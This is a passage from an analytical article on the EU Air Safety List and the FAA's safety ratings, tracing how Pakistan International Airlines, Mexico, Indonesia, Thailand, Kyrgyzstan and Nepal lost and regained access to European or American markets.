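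An airline can also ask the EU's General Court to annul its listing, and normally has two months to do so. The EU courts do not appear to have annulled a listing in the list's twenty years, and there seems to be little case law on the subject. Judges tend to leave technical assessments to specialists, and a lawsuit can easily take more than a year. The Air Safety Committee meets two or three times a year, so an airline that can fix its problems will usually do better to go back to the committee.

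### What the list does for passengers

The regulation also requires anyone who sells a flight to tell the passenger which airline will operate it, and to tell them if that changes. Airlines, ticket sellers, aviation authorities and airports must draw passengers' attention to the list.

These duties apply to some flights that the EU has no power to stop. If someone in Paris buys a single ticket to Nairobi and onwards to a smaller Kenyan town, the seller must name the airline on the last leg, even though that flight is entirely within Kenya. If the Commission lists the airline after the booking, the passenger may refuse the flight and choose either a refund or another route.

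A Eurobarometer survey, the EU's regular opinion poll, found that 50 per cent of Europeans know the list exists but only 12 per cent consult it before flying, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Some 75 per cent trust the EU to update it on safety grounds, without political or economic influence. Only 8 per cent would still book with a listed airline. Suleiman (2026), in *These are all the carriers banned from flying in Europe*, adds that 81 per cent would take some action if an airline appeared on the list, but only 36 per cent would avoid booking with it altogether.

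The survey ran from 24 February to 1 March 2026 and measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do, especially when the listed airline is the only one flying to a remote town. The trust figure probably also includes many people who had barely heard of the list before the interviewer mentioned it. Because so few people check the list for themselves, it probably protects passengers mainly through the ban itself and through the companies that sell tickets.

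### The separate permit, and how Pakistan International Airlines lost it

The permit that Air Express Algeria failed to get is called a third-country operator authorisation. Under rules adopted in 2014, every non-EU airline needs one from EASA before it can fly commercially to the EU. The list bans airlines that could otherwise apply for this permit. EASA can refuse, suspend or revoke a permit without a vote by the member states, and the airline can appeal to EASA's Board of Appeal.

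If EASA refuses an airline a permit on safety grounds, the airline can also be put on the list, as happened to Fly Baghdad in 2023, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission updates EU Air Safety List and bans Fly Baghdad*. For an airline that already lacks a permit, the listing mostly adds a public warning. A 2019 evaluation found that the permit system and the list needed to fit together better, according to a Commission report on EU Monitor. The criteria, revised in 2023, explicitly count EASA's permit decisions as evidence.

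Pakistan International Airlines (PIA) has had trouble with both the list and the permit. In March 2007, the Commission used the list to allow PIA to fly only its Boeing 777s to the EU, and it lifted the restriction that November. PIA had much greater trouble with the permit in 2020.

On 22 May that year, a PIA Airbus crashed in Karachi, killing 97 of the 99 people on board. A month later, while presenting the first findings on the crash, Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots had suspect licences, because other people had apparently sat their exams for them. Six days later, EASA announced that it was suspending PIA's permit for six months from 1 July. Its two main reasons were that the licences raised doubts about whether Pakistan could oversee its airlines, and that PIA had not resolved an earlier finding about its safety management system, the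 procedures an airline is supposed to use to spot and control its own risks.

The minister's figure was much too high, and Pakistan eventually cancelled only about 50 licences. But an authority that cannot quickly tell which of its pilots are qualified has a serious problem even if most of them are. ICAO raised a significant safety concern about Pakistan's licensing that September and withdrew it in January 2022. EASA had extended its suspension in the meantime and did not lift it until 29 November 2024. PIA resumed flights to Paris on 10 January 2025, after four and a half years.

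Press reports put PIA's lost revenue at about 40 billion rupees ($144 million) a year. The airline had been losing money long before 2020, so the suspension explains only part of its difficulties. CAPA's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List and adds Air Tanzania* (2024) reports that another Pakistani airline, Airblue, received its own permit at about the time PIA regained access. The Commission was still briefing the Air Safety Committee on Pakistan in 2026.

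The permit let EASA act within days, whereas an ordinary listing would have taken months. But PIA never appeared on the list during those years, so a European tourist who checked the list before buying a domestic ticket from Karachi to Islamabad would have found no warning about the airline, even though EASA had barred it from flying to Paris.

### The list in 2026

The update that banned Air Express Algeria was the 48th. It also removed all airlines from Kyrgyzstan. Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), a copy of the Commission's press release, gives the breakdown of the 154 airlines now banned:

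| Reason for the ban | Airlines | Where they are certified |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate oversight by the national authority | 126 | Twelve African countries: Tanzania, Sudan, Eritrea, Djibouti, Libya, Sierra Leone, Liberia, Equatorial Guinea, São Tomé and Príncipe, both Congos and Angola (with two exceptions). Four elsewhere: Afghanistan, Nepal, Armenia and Suriname |
| Serious safety deficiencies | 22 | Russia |
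| Serious safety deficiencies | 6 | Algeria (Air Express Algeria), Iran (Iran Aseman Airlines), Iraq (Fly Baghdad and Iraqi Airways), Venezuela (Avior Airlines), Zimbabwe (Air Zimbabwe) |

The Commission does not seem to have published another update as of 5 December 2026. One may come soon, since the previous winter's appeared on 8 December. On 4 December, Nepal's tourism minister was still describing plans to get his country off the list, according to Peoples' Review's *Nepal steps up diplomatic, legal efforts to exit EU flight ban* (2026).

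The number of banned airlines is a poor measure of how safe the world's airlines are. It was 129 in December 2024 and had risen to 169 by a later update described in EU Reporter's *Aviation Strategy for Europe*, when Suriname and Tanzania were under country-wide bans and Kyrgyzstan was still on the list. A single decision about one country can add or remove a dozen or more airlines, many of which have never flown to Europe. The number also changes when a banned country's authority issues or cancels airlines' certificates.

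Of the 154 airlines, 88 are African, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), and none is from the EU. The rules apply to airlines of every nationality, but member states deal with faults at European airlines through their own inspections and penalties. This is defensible, because the EU can correct its own authorities directly and has no such power over Sudan's, but it means that European officials use the list only against foreign airlines.

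### Exclusion compared with the American freeze

Under a Category 2 rating, an airline can keep its existing flights to the United States, but an airline in Annex A may not fly to the EU at all with its own aircraft and crews. It may still sell seats on aircraft that it wet-leases from an airline that is not banned, even if they are painted with its name.

The European approach is easier to justify as a safety measure, because it stops existing flights as well as new ones. But it is harder to use against a country with heavy traffic to Europe, because a ban disrupts travel immediately and is likely to anger the other government. The FAA, by contrast, could downgrade Mexico in 2021 without cancelling any existing flights. The EU's milder options are partial restrictions and closer monitoring, which also let it put off a decision about an important airline.

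The EU can also exempt a safe airline from a country-wide ban, which the FAA cannot do because an IASA rating applies to the whole country. This is fairer to an airline that has invested in safety despite a weak authority at home. But it may also give the government less reason to reform its aviation authority once its national carrier can fly to Europe again. Angola may be an example, since almost all of its other airlines are still banned seven years after TAAG regained full access.

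## How Mexico and Indonesia lost and regained their standing

The FAA has downgraded Mexico twice, for about four months in 2010 and for nearly 28 months from May 2021. Indonesia spent more than nine years in Category 2 and almost eleven under an EU ban. Thailand took more than nine years to regain the FAA's Category 1 rating, although the EU never banned its airlines as a group. Foreign pressure was only one of the reasons all three countries recovered.

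### Mexico's two downgrades

The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in the summer of 2010, according to a report of the announcement on the travel blog Sightseers' Delight (*FAA*, 2010). The FAA restored Category 1 that December, and Mexico kept it for more than ten years.

The FAA reassessed Mexico's aviation authority between October 2020 and February 2021, and announced a second downgrade on 25 May 2021. *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) cited "several areas of non-compliance" but did not list them. The magazine Airways reported 12 problems.

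On 20 May, five days before the FAA's announcement, Mexico published a reform of its Civil Aviation Law. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Mexico Updates Civil Aviation Law After U.S. Audit* (2021), the FAA's auditors had found that the law and its regulations differed from international standards, including on permits and licences. The timing suggests that Congress hoped to fix some of these problems before the FAA announced its decision. But Mexico had not yet had time to show that it enforced the new law, and it took more than two years after that to satisfy the FAA.

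The downgrade brought the usual freeze on routes and code-shares. Delta Air Lines, which had a joint venture with Aeromexico, had to remove its code from Aeromexico's flights, the trade publication AIN (2021) reported. Before the downgrade, for example, Delta could sell a trip from Atlanta to Oaxaca via Mexico City entirely under its own flight numbers, even if Aeromexico flew the second leg. Afterwards, it could do so only for the leg it flew itself.

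Delta said it could still adjust its schedules to Mexico and add flights, which Mexican airlines could not do. Suppose Mexican airlines operated 30 of the 100 weekly flights on a route. If American airlines added 20 flights, the Mexican share would fall from 30 to 25 per cent, even with no cancellations. The timing was also bad for Mexican airlines, because the industry was rebuilding its schedules after the pandemic.

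Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told an investors' conference that the decision was "not about Aeromexico" but about whether Mexico's authority had the right procedures. Delta had a commercial interest in defending its partner, but IASA does work this way, and Mexican airlines suffered the consequences of faults that only their government could correct.

### How Mexico recovered, and for how long

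The FAA returned Mexico to Category 1 on 14 September 2023. In *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023), the FAA stressed its own help, saying it had signed technical assistance agreements with Mexico's aviation authority and sent a team of safety experts several times over the two years. According to International Airport Review's *IATA welcomes Mexico's return to FAA's category 1 aviation safety rating* (2023), the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, pointed instead to joint work by the aviation authority and Mexico's transport ministry.

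Both accounts may be right. The FAA assessed Mexico and also helped it fix its deficiencies, which probably made the work go faster. This dual role also makes the result harder to interpret, since an agency has some interest in a country passing after spending two years helping it.

American pressure explains much of the timing of Mexico's reforms. The FAA's 2021 announcement cited no accident, and Mexico changed its law only after the FAA's auditors had criticised it. The government also had a domestic reason to want the rating back, because no Mexican airline could start flights to the United States from Felipe Ángeles, the new airport it had opened north of Mexico City in March 2022, while the freeze lasted. President López Obrador announced that Mexico had regained the rating several days before the FAA made it official, according to Mexico News Daily.

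The second downgrade may mean that Mexico's 2010 fixes were never thorough. Four months is long enough to amend regulations and put files in order, but hardly long enough to recruit and train inspectors. Alternatively, Mexico may have fixed everything in 2010 and then fallen behind. ICAO keeps amending its standards, so a country whose laws complied in 2010 could fail in 2021 because it had not updated them. The legal gaps that Holland & Knight describe would fit this explanation well. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the FAA did not publish its detailed findings either time.

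Under both explanations, a Category 1 rating did not guarantee that Mexico would maintain its oversight. Mexico took about seven times as long to fix its oversight the second time, and the fix may last longer, but Mexico has held the restored rating for only a little over three years.

### Indonesia's accidents and the ban of 2007

On 1 January 2007, a Boeing 737 of the Indonesian budget airline Adam Air crashed into the sea off Sulawesi, killing all 102 people on board. In March, a 737 of the national carrier, Garuda Indonesia, overran the runway at Yogyakarta and burned, killing 21. Indonesia's aviation authority audited the country's airlines and concluded that none met the relevant safety standards. The FAA moved Indonesia to Category 2 in April.

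The EU followed in the summer of 2007 with a ban on all 51 Indonesian airlines. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 787/2007* (2007) relied heavily on Indonesia's own audit, the American downgrade, and an ICAO audit and its follow-up, which had found serious shortcomings in the country's aviation authority. The European Commission also complained that Indonesian officials had not answered its questions adequately or on time.

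The Commission wrote that the American downgrade amounted "effectively to an operating ban". For Indonesia this was nearly true, because its airlines had no flights to the United States and the downgrade stopped them from starting any. The European ban also cancelled no scheduled flights, since no Indonesian airline had any to the EU at the time, according to Dawn's *EU bans all Indonesian airlines* (2007). Garuda had served Rome and Amsterdam until 2005 and planned to return to Amsterdam in 2008, according to the BBC's *EU bans all Indonesian airlines*.

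The ban therefore did its damage through that lost plan and bad publicity. European travel agents had to warn customers who might take domestic flights in Indonesia. An EU official told reporters that the airlines were "really unsafe". Indonesia's ambassador insisted they were safe, although his own country's authority had just found otherwise.

### Releasing airlines one at a time

Garuda was off the list within about two years. Indonesia wrote new safety regulations and, on 10 June 2009, issued new certificates under them to the airlines Garuda, Airfast, Mandala and Premiair. European experts arrived five days later to check whether the Indonesian aviation authority was supervising the airlines in practice. They found that it now had a system for tracking each fault an inspector identified, the airline's deadline for correcting it, and any extension.

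The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 619/2009* (2009) removed these four airlines from the list in July and kept 47 others on it. Garuda and Airfast had gone through a complete audit, but the authority had checked Mandala and Premiair only against the new requirements. One Premiair aircraft still lacked a collision avoidance system, which the airline had until the end of November to install.

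In February 2009, Indonesia formally notified ICAO of differences between its rules on aircraft operations and the ICAO standards. The Commission thought some of these differences could harm safety. Indonesia withdrew the notice in March and sent a shorter one in May. It would apply the new standards to all its airlines from 30 November, but the four released airlines had to meet them immediately.

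This gave an airline that wanted to fly to Europe a reason to invest in safety without waiting for the whole country to improve. Garuda announced an expansion just nine days after it came off the EU blacklist, according to Air Cargo News' *Garuda off EU blacklist announces expansion* (2009). The authority could also concentrate its few good inspectors on a handful of airlines and try out the new rules on those airlines. An operator of small aircraft in Papua had much less to gain, since it would never fly to Europe.

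The effect on the government is harder to judge. Releasing the national carrier from the ban presumably weakened the pressure to reform the rest of the system, as with TAAG in Angola. Consistent with this, only four Indonesian airlines were exempt by December 2015, no more than in July 2009.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2322* (2015) reported that Indonesia's aviation authority did not always follow its procedures for inspecting airlines. Inspectors reported few faults, and the authority did not always enforce deadlines. It was responsible for about 59 certificates, and some of the airlines were growing very fast. Lion Air, the country's largest budget airline, had many inexperienced pilots and comparatively low requirements for promoting them to captain, which the Commission thought might explain its many unstable approaches to landing. Lion Air,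 its sister airline Batik Air and Garuda's budget subsidiary Citilink all asked to be removed from the EU Air Safety List that autumn, and the Commission refused.

Six months later, the European Commission removed all three airlines from the Air Safety List. European experts had visited in April 2016 and found that each airline had good systems for managing its own safety. They were less impressed by the authority, which had recently hired many inspectors but not yet trained them in inspection methods. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/963* (2016), which released the airlines, also stated that the authority "clearly needs" to improve its oversight. The Commission had justified the 2009 releases mainly by the authority's supervision of the four airlines, but in 2016 it gave more weight to the airlines' own evidence. This was reasonable as a judgement on three companies, but it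 weakened the link between access to Europe and reform of the state's safety oversight.

The FAA was pressing Indonesia's aviation authority at the same time. It assessed the authority in February 2016, made seven findings and returned in May. Indonesian officials told the Commission that they had resolved all seven, although the FAA still wanted monthly reports on inspector training. The FAA restored Indonesia's Category 1 rating that August.

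The EU removed all remaining Indonesian airlines from its Air Safety List on 14 June 2018. In March, European experts had spent ten days in Indonesia, visiting the aviation authority, six airlines and two remote bases. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/871* (2018) records a larger staff, a growing budget and a clear decision to base national rules on ICAO's, after years of switching between regulatory models. Since 2017, the authority had revoked 4 certificates, suspended 11 and sent 21 warning letters. Foreign experts worked at the authority and coached its inspectors. ICAO's auditors had reported serious shortcomings before the 2007 ban, but Indonesia scored 80.34 per cent in an ICAO visit in October 2017, well above the world average.

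Seven Indonesian airlines had already left the list before the EU removed the rest, according to AIN (2018). Removing the rest made little commercial difference because those seven included every Indonesian airline with the money and aircraft to fly to Europe, as TravelMole's *All Indonesian airlines removed from EU banned list* (2018) pointed out. Only Garuda was flying to the EU.

Indonesia went on reforming when it had few flights to Europe left to win, which is a problem for the theory that governments lose interest once their main airline is free of the ban. National pride and tourism may explain part of this, since most of the country's domestic airlines remained on the list as a warning to visitors. The ICAO audit of 2014 and the American assessment of 2016 also identified faults for the authority to correct. Most of the documented improvement in inspections came after 2015, when ICAO,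 the FAA and the EU were all examining the same small group of officials, so the EU ban alone cannot be credited.

The accidents may well have started the process. Indonesia's authority condemned its own airlines before the EU did, and might have tightened its rules without any ban. The ban probably mattered more for what came next. It made the new certificates valuable to Garuda, and it brought in outside experts who checked whether inspectors followed up the faults they found. Technical help then addressed the lack of experience in carrying out inspections, which neither pressure nor new laws could fix quickly.

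Indonesia's later record is mixed. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, four months after the EU lifted its ban, and a Sriwijaya Air 737 crashed in January 2021, killing 251 people in total. European experts had visited Sriwijaya in 2018 and approved of its safety management, though they wanted it to keep better track of maintenance. Two crashes are too few to judge an authority by, and the design of the MAX was a major cause of the first. The EU has not put Indonesia back on its list. The country is missing from the FAA's ratings of April 2025, however. The Category 1 rating it took nine years to regain seems to have lapsed, probably because none of its airlines flies to the United States or carries an American airline's code.

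### Thailand and three different verdicts

ICAO issued a significant safety concern about Thailand's oversight in February 2015, according to TAT News (2015), the news service of the country's tourism authority. In March, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, 50 Sky Shades reported. In June, ICAO added Thailand to its public list of countries with such concerns, which already included 12 others. The FAA downgraded Thailand at the start of December. Its reasons included a shortage of technical staff, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

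The EU also found problems with the same authority that autumn but did not ban any Thai airlines. EASA's team visited from 9 to 12 November, called the authority "relatively weak and overloaded" and made observations that matched ICAO's findings. On 10 December, the Commission announced in *Aviation* (2015) that it would monitor Thailand closely and might list its airlines later. Five days later, Thai Airways received its European permit, according to Airwise's *Thai Receives All-Clear For EU Flights* (2015).

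The three bodies used ICAO standards differently. ICAO and the FAA judged how the authority was performing at the time, regardless of any promise to improve. The Commission could also consider whether the authority was willing to improve and whether the airlines were safe. Thailand had turned its aviation department into an autonomous authority within months and was hiring inspectors. Senior officials came to Brussels, and the authority planned to adopt European safety rules with EASA's help. According to The Himalayan Times' *EU keeps Thai airlines off safety blacklist pending upgrades* (2015), this commitment "at the highest level" persuaded the Commission.

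In 2015 the EU also had a new permit system, which it had lacked in Indonesia's case. EASA could use it to examine Thai Airways directly, so the Commission no longer had to choose between trusting the Thai authority and banning the airlines it supervised.

A less flattering explanation is that a ban would have been expensive. Thai Airways flew to 11 European destinations. No Thai airline flew to the United States, so the American downgrade disrupted nothing. Several other decisions can be compared in the same way:

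| Decision | Flights at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU on Indonesia, 2007 | No scheduled flights to the EU | Ban on all 51 airlines |
| EU on Albania, 2007 | Two airlines flying to the EU | No ban, despite a weak authority |
| EU on TAAG of Angola, 2007 | Flights to the EU | Full ban on the airline |
| EU on Kazakhstan, 2009 | Air Astana's flights to the EU | Ban on all airlines except Air Astana, whose flights the EU froze at their existing level |
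| FAA on Thailand, 2015 | None | Category 2 |
| EU on Thailand, 2015 | Thai Airways' flights to 11 destinations | No ban |
| FAA on Mexico, 2021 | Many flights | Category 2, with existing flights continuing |

The EU banned whole countries more readily when a ban would stop few flights, but Angola's TAAG is an exception. The Commission banned it after French inspectors had repeatedly found serious faults in its aircraft. In Albania, European experts had visited both airlines and found them safe. Evidence about each airline's safety therefore explains some of the pattern, but the Commission could have such evidence only for airlines that already flew to Europe, so others had little chance to prove themselves before a ban.

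Kazakhstan's case is the hardest to reconcile with Thailand's, because its ban also followed warnings from ICAO. Its failings were probably worse. Kazakh officials had issued most airworthiness certificates without inspecting the aircraft, and some airline certificates they reported revoked in April 2009 were listed as valid again in June. But ICAO had also rejected Kazakhstan's plans because they lacked firm dates for the most urgent corrections. In 2015, the Thai authority told the EU's Air Safety Committee that building a good system mattered more than setting deadlines it could not meet, and the Commission still gave it time.

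### Why Thailand's American rating took so long

ICAO withdrew its warning about Thailand in October 2017, but the country did not return to Category 1 until 22 April 2025. The Thai aviation authority, CAAT, writes in *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) that the reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings. Both sides signed a record closing all of them on 12 March 2025. The Thaiger's *Thailand aviation upgraded to category 1, opening US flights* dates the 36 findings to 2015 instead. If CAAT's account is right, Thailand corrected years-old problems in about four months.

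Thailand may have had little reason to hurry. Its airlines had no American routes for the FAA to freeze, and Thai Airways already had its European permit. When the upgrade came, no airline was flying between Thailand and the United States, according to ch-aviation (2025). United Airlines began flying to Bangkok that October, after an absence of more than 11 years, and CAAT (2025) presented this as a result of the new rating. But Category 2 had never stopped American airlines from flying to Thailand, so the two events are at most loosely connected.

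Foreign pressure explains the speed of Thailand's first reforms much better than it explains their eventual outcome. In 2015, the country faced new restrictions in Asia and the threat of losing its routes to Europe, and it created a new aviation authority within months. This was easier because the military government that had taken power the year before could reorganise a department without waiting for an elected parliament. European experts then helped train and guide the new authority. The American rating gave Thailand a further target, but it did not make the country move quickly because no flights were at risk.

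## Long bans on Kyrgyzstan and Nepal

The EU banned every airline from Kyrgyzstan in October 2006 and kept the ban until June 2026. It banned every Nepali airline in December 2013 and has not let any of them back. Both countries had few, if any, flights to Europe to lose, much like Thailand in the American market. Kyrgyzstan still carried out a thorough reform eventually. Nepal has tried for more than 15 years to pass two bills and has not succeeded.

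### How Kyrgyzstan got off the list

European experts visited Kyrgyzstan in September 2006 and found two main problems, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026). The aviation authority lacked the capacity to apply and enforce ICAO's standards, and most of the airlines they inspected held Kyrgyz certificates but had their main place of business in another country. An inspector in Bishkek would struggle to oversee, for example, an aircraft that flew cargo around the Gulf all year. The Commission banned all Kyrgyz airlines in October 2006.

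The European Commission (2014) named both Kyrgyzstan and Nepal among the countries it was consulting. The talks with Kyrgyzstan evidently lapsed, because the Commission later wrote of "renewed contacts" from 2023. EASA then began a technical assistance project, which included a rehearsal of an EU assessment visit. According to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025), the rehearsal found that the Kyrgyz authority's structure suited its size, but that it was not effective enough in practice. The rehearsal also found gaps in Kyrgyz rules in five areas that ICAO's annexes cover, including crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. It was also unclear who should investigate serious incidents.

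By October 2025, Parliament had adopted a new Air Code, and the authority reported that it had doubled its staff in operations, licensing and airworthiness. It had also tried out its new certification procedures on four airlines, so that inspectors and companies could practise before the rules took effect. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025), the European Commission praised the authority's director-general and its use of outside experts, but refused to send an assessment team until the new law applied and the authority had recertified every airline. The Commission also wanted the number of airlines to be proportionate to the authority's capacity.

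Kyrgyzstan met that last condition mainly by closing airlines down. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the authority reassessed all of them and cut the number of active certificates from 21 to eight, according to The Times of Central Asia. (ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) counts seven.) Together with the doubling of staff, this gives a rough measure of how much more attention each airline could receive:

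2 × 21 ÷ 8 ≈ 5 times as many staff per airline

For a poor country, this is much cheaper than hiring five times as many inspectors, and it also removes the weakest companies.

A European team visited in March 2026. By the Air Safety Committee's meeting in May, the authority had dealt with 19 of the team's 23 observations and 7 of its 12 recommendations. The Commission decided that the new laws gave the authority an acceptable basis for certifying and overseeing airlines, and that the authority had made significant progress in applying them. The Commission still saw weaknesses in refresher training, document control and non-destructive testing, which uses methods such as ultrasound to find cracks without damaging the part. Kyrgyzstan must now report to the Commission before each committee meeting, and member states are to prioritise ramp inspections of its airlines.

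The EU can lift a ban before a country has fixed everything, but the country must prove what it has fixed. Armenia told the committee in November 2025 that it had closed 31 of 58 observations. The Commission could not confirm this because Armenia had relied on its own interpretation of what counted as closed. Armenian inspectors had completed checklists without checking key requirements and certified a helicopter company using a checklist on working hours for aeroplane crews.

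It is less clear why Kyrgyzstan acted after so many years, but one likely reason is that the state now owns an airline that plans to fly to Europe. Asman Airlines was only two years old when the ban ended, and had started as a regional airline because of the ban, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies* (2026). In March 2026, its parent company agreed to buy two Airbus A321s, which it plans to use for flights to Germany from 2027 if Asman gets its European permit. Contacts with the Commission resumed before Asman was launched, so the airline cannot have started the process, but it gave the government a reason to finish it.

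### Nepal's accidents and its unsplit authority

In September 2012, a Sita Air flight crashed just after leaving Kathmandu, killing 19 people, including seven British trekkers on their way to Everest. It was one of seven fatal crashes in Nepal in five years, according to the British Mountaineering Council's article *Nepali airlines added to EU ban list*. When the EU imposed its ban in December 2013, the transport commissioner, Siim Kallas, said he hoped it would help Nepal's authorities improve safety. He also asked EASA to prepare an assistance project.

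Two months later, European experts assessed six Nepali airlines to see whether the Commission could ease the ban. Sita Air could not show that it operated safely, but Yeti Airlines, Buddha Air, Tara Air and Shree Airlines had a "good understanding of safety-management issues", FlightGlobal reported. The Commission exempted none of the four, although it had exempted Garuda when Indonesia was under a similar ban. Later accidents at two of the four make that decision look less harsh. A Tara Air crash in May 2022 killed 22 people, and a Yeti Airlines crash at Pokhara in January 2023 killed 72.

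A European ambassador to Nepal, Nona Deprez, said that the country's aviation system was unsafe, not its aircraft, according to The Diplomat's *EU Keeps Ban on Nepali Aircraft Flying in Its Airspace* (2025). Much of the concern is about the Civil Aviation Authority of Nepal (CAAN), which regulates safety but also runs the airports and air navigation services. If a CAAN inspector finds a fault in a runway, CAAN has to pay for the repair and loses money while the runway is closed. Its director-general awards large construction contracts and also oversees the projects' compliance with the rules.

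Nepal has been trying to split CAAN since before the EU ban. The government first announced the split in its plan for 2007 to 2010 and promised it to ICAO during a 2009 audit (Prasain, 2022, *Nepal wants to be off aviation blacklist*). The table shows what happened next and is based mostly on Prasain (2026), *15 ministers, 15 years later, Nepal’s aviation overhaul remains grounded*.

| Date | What happened to the legislation |
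|---|---|
| 2014 | A Spanish consultancy produces the first draft, at a cost of $4.2 million |
| February 2020 | The government registers two bills in Parliament |
| August 2021 | The upper house passes both unanimously |
| March 2022 | The tourism minister stops them on the day of the lower house debate, citing objections from CAAN staff. Parliament's session ends two weeks later |
| 2023 | The bills get as far as the prime minister's office and stay there |
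| February 2025 | Another minister registers them again, but they stall when protests bring political upheaval |
| October 2026 | The bills reach the lower house a few hours before its session ends |

Several unnamed sources told the Kathmandu Post that CAAN's director-general had stopped the bills in 2023 by assuring political leaders that the EU would lift the ban anyway (Prasain, 2023, *European Commission extends its decade-long ban on Nepali airlines*). The EU kept the ban that November. If the sources are right, the head of the authority undermined the reform by telling leaders that the ban would end without it.

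In its May 2026 budget, the current government committed to splitting CAAN by mid-January 2027. The Kathmandu Post's *Nepal's EU air safety delisting plan at risk as aviation bills stall* (2026) reported that the October delay had put this date in doubt. The government has the votes to pass the bills, but the new bodies could take several months to set up, according to analysts cited in *Nepal will Luftfahrtbehörde CAAN in zwei Einrichtungen aufspalten* (2026), a German trade report. As of 4 December, the ministry was waiting for Parliament to return and had drafted a third bill on accident investigation. Peoples' Review reports that the tourism minister presented Nepal's case in Brussels on 11 November and said the response was positive. The Commission has not announced a decision.

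### Whether the EU requires more than ICAO

ICAO withdrew its significant safety concern about Nepal in 2017, but the EU has kept its ban in place for about nine years since then. Pakistan International Airlines waited less than three years for its European permit after ICAO cleared Pakistan. The EU is supposed to judge airlines by international standards, so Nepal has some reason to complain if the organisation that wrote those standards no longer sees an urgent problem. The EU's criteria also don't set a threshold for Nepal to aim for.

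A state that has dealt with the immediate danger behind an ICAO safety concern may still fall well short of the standards. ICAO also agrees with the EU that CAAN should not be both regulator and service provider. In August 2022, five years after withdrawing its concern about Nepal, it formally asked the country to separate the two roles.

The EU may not require the two bills. Its ambassador, Veronique Lorenzo, said in May 2026 that the EU had never asked for new legislation, only for "independent functioning to end the conflict of interest". Nepal had tried to solve the problem without legislation in 2022, when CAAN adopted an internal regulation separating its two roles. The EU Delegation to Nepal (2022) said that European experts had assessed this regulation and now had to check on site whether CAAN was applying it. After their visit in September 2023, the Commission told CAAN that it still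 doubted the authority's capacity to meet international standards. It asked CAAN, Nepal Airlines and Shree Airlines to find the root causes of their faults and correct them.

The EU therefore seems to apply the same standards as ICAO but to require more proof. This is reasonable, since ICAO is withdrawing a warning about one failing while the Commission is deciding whether to let airlines carry passengers to Europe. It also means Nepal could pass both bills and remain on the list. A new regulator with the same inspectors and working methods would have less of a conflict of interest but might be no better at overseeing airlines.

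### What a ban costs, and who pays

Onlinekhabar reports that critics in Nepal argue the ban matters little because no Nepali airline flies to Europe, but that aviation experts warn it could hinder charter and emergency flights. A Nepali airline could get round the ban with a wet lease, which means hiring another airline's aircraft and crew, but the expense makes a long and competitive route even harder to run at a profit.

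The indirect costs may be larger. Birendra Bahadur Basnet, who runs Buddha Air, the country's largest private airline, told Prasain that the ban had discouraged European airlines from expanding their services to Nepal. He thought it might also have put off wealthy tourists and made it harder to fill the new international airport at Bhairahawa. The tourism minister says the ban has raised the cost of air insurance for visitors. A European company that sells an Everest trek with a domestic flight may also have to name a banned airline in its brochure.

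Nobody seems to have measured these losses, and Basnet said they were difficult to quantify. They have not stopped tourism from growing. Nepal received more than 116,000 visitors in April 2025, its highest monthly figure in five years, according to Everest Chronicle. The effect of the ban is also hard to separate from that of the crashes. A trekker may avoid Nepali airlines because of the Pokhara crash without having heard of the EU's list.

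The losses from the ban, even if large, don't fall on the people who could get it lifted. In The Kathmandu Post's *Tourism hamstrung as government delays passing twin aviation bills* (2022), CAAN's former head Sanjiv Gautam said that neither the minister nor the director-general loses anything from delay and that "it's the country that will lose." The ban hurts hotels, airlines and travellers, while CAAN's managers would lose power and control of contracts if the government split the agency. Employee unions have also opposed the split, according to New Business Age's *Will the EU Lift its Ban on Nepali Airlines*. Nepal has had fifteen tourism ministers in about fifteen years, so few of them could have expected to still be in office when the EU lifted the ban.

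Market access therefore works as an incentive only if the people who would benefit can influence those who have to act. In Kyrgyzstan, the state owned the airline that wanted to fly to Germany, and the cabinet brought the new Air Code into effect early so that recertification could begin. In Nepal, the ban mainly hurts private businesses, and a few officials and unions have blocked the reform for years.

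### Countries that cannot afford inspectors

Some governments may want to reform but lack the money. European experts visited Suriname in February 2025 and found that its aviation authority had too few staff, inspectors who were not fully qualified and no budget for refresher training. Parliament had not amended the aviation law since 2002, so problems that ICAO identified in 2009 remained, including inspectors' lack of power to enter facilities and see documents. The Commission named the lack of stable funding and the absence of enforcement as fundamental obstacles to effective oversight.

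A ban does not provide that funding, and may reduce it if the authority depends on fees from airlines. Most of Suriname's listed airlines are small, and an authority has to maintain laws, manuals and trained specialists even if it supervises only a few airlines. Closing weak airlines, as Kyrgyzstan did, reduces spending on inspections but not these fixed costs. It also harms countries where small aircraft are the only quick way to reach remote towns.

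EASA runs technical assistance projects in banned countries, and the Commission invites member states to respond to further requests for help. In June 2026, CAAN and the aircraft manufacturer ATR held an EU-backed course in Kathmandu on crew training, pilots' decision-making and fatigue. A workshop for South Asian regulators on keeping aircraft airworthy was due to follow a week later. European officials told Everest Chronicle that they were moving from one-off projects to longer-term cooperation.

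Such help is most useful when a government already intends to reform. In Kyrgyzstan, the practice assessment gave the authority a list of faults to correct before the real one. Nepal has had offers of assistance since the day of its ban, but foreign trainers cannot pass its laws or protect its inspectors from political pressure. Training also does little if a country cannot pay its inspectors enough to keep them.

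### Complaints that the list is unfair

African governments and airlines have long complained that the list is opaque, stigmatising and protectionist, and IATA has also criticised its lack of transparency.

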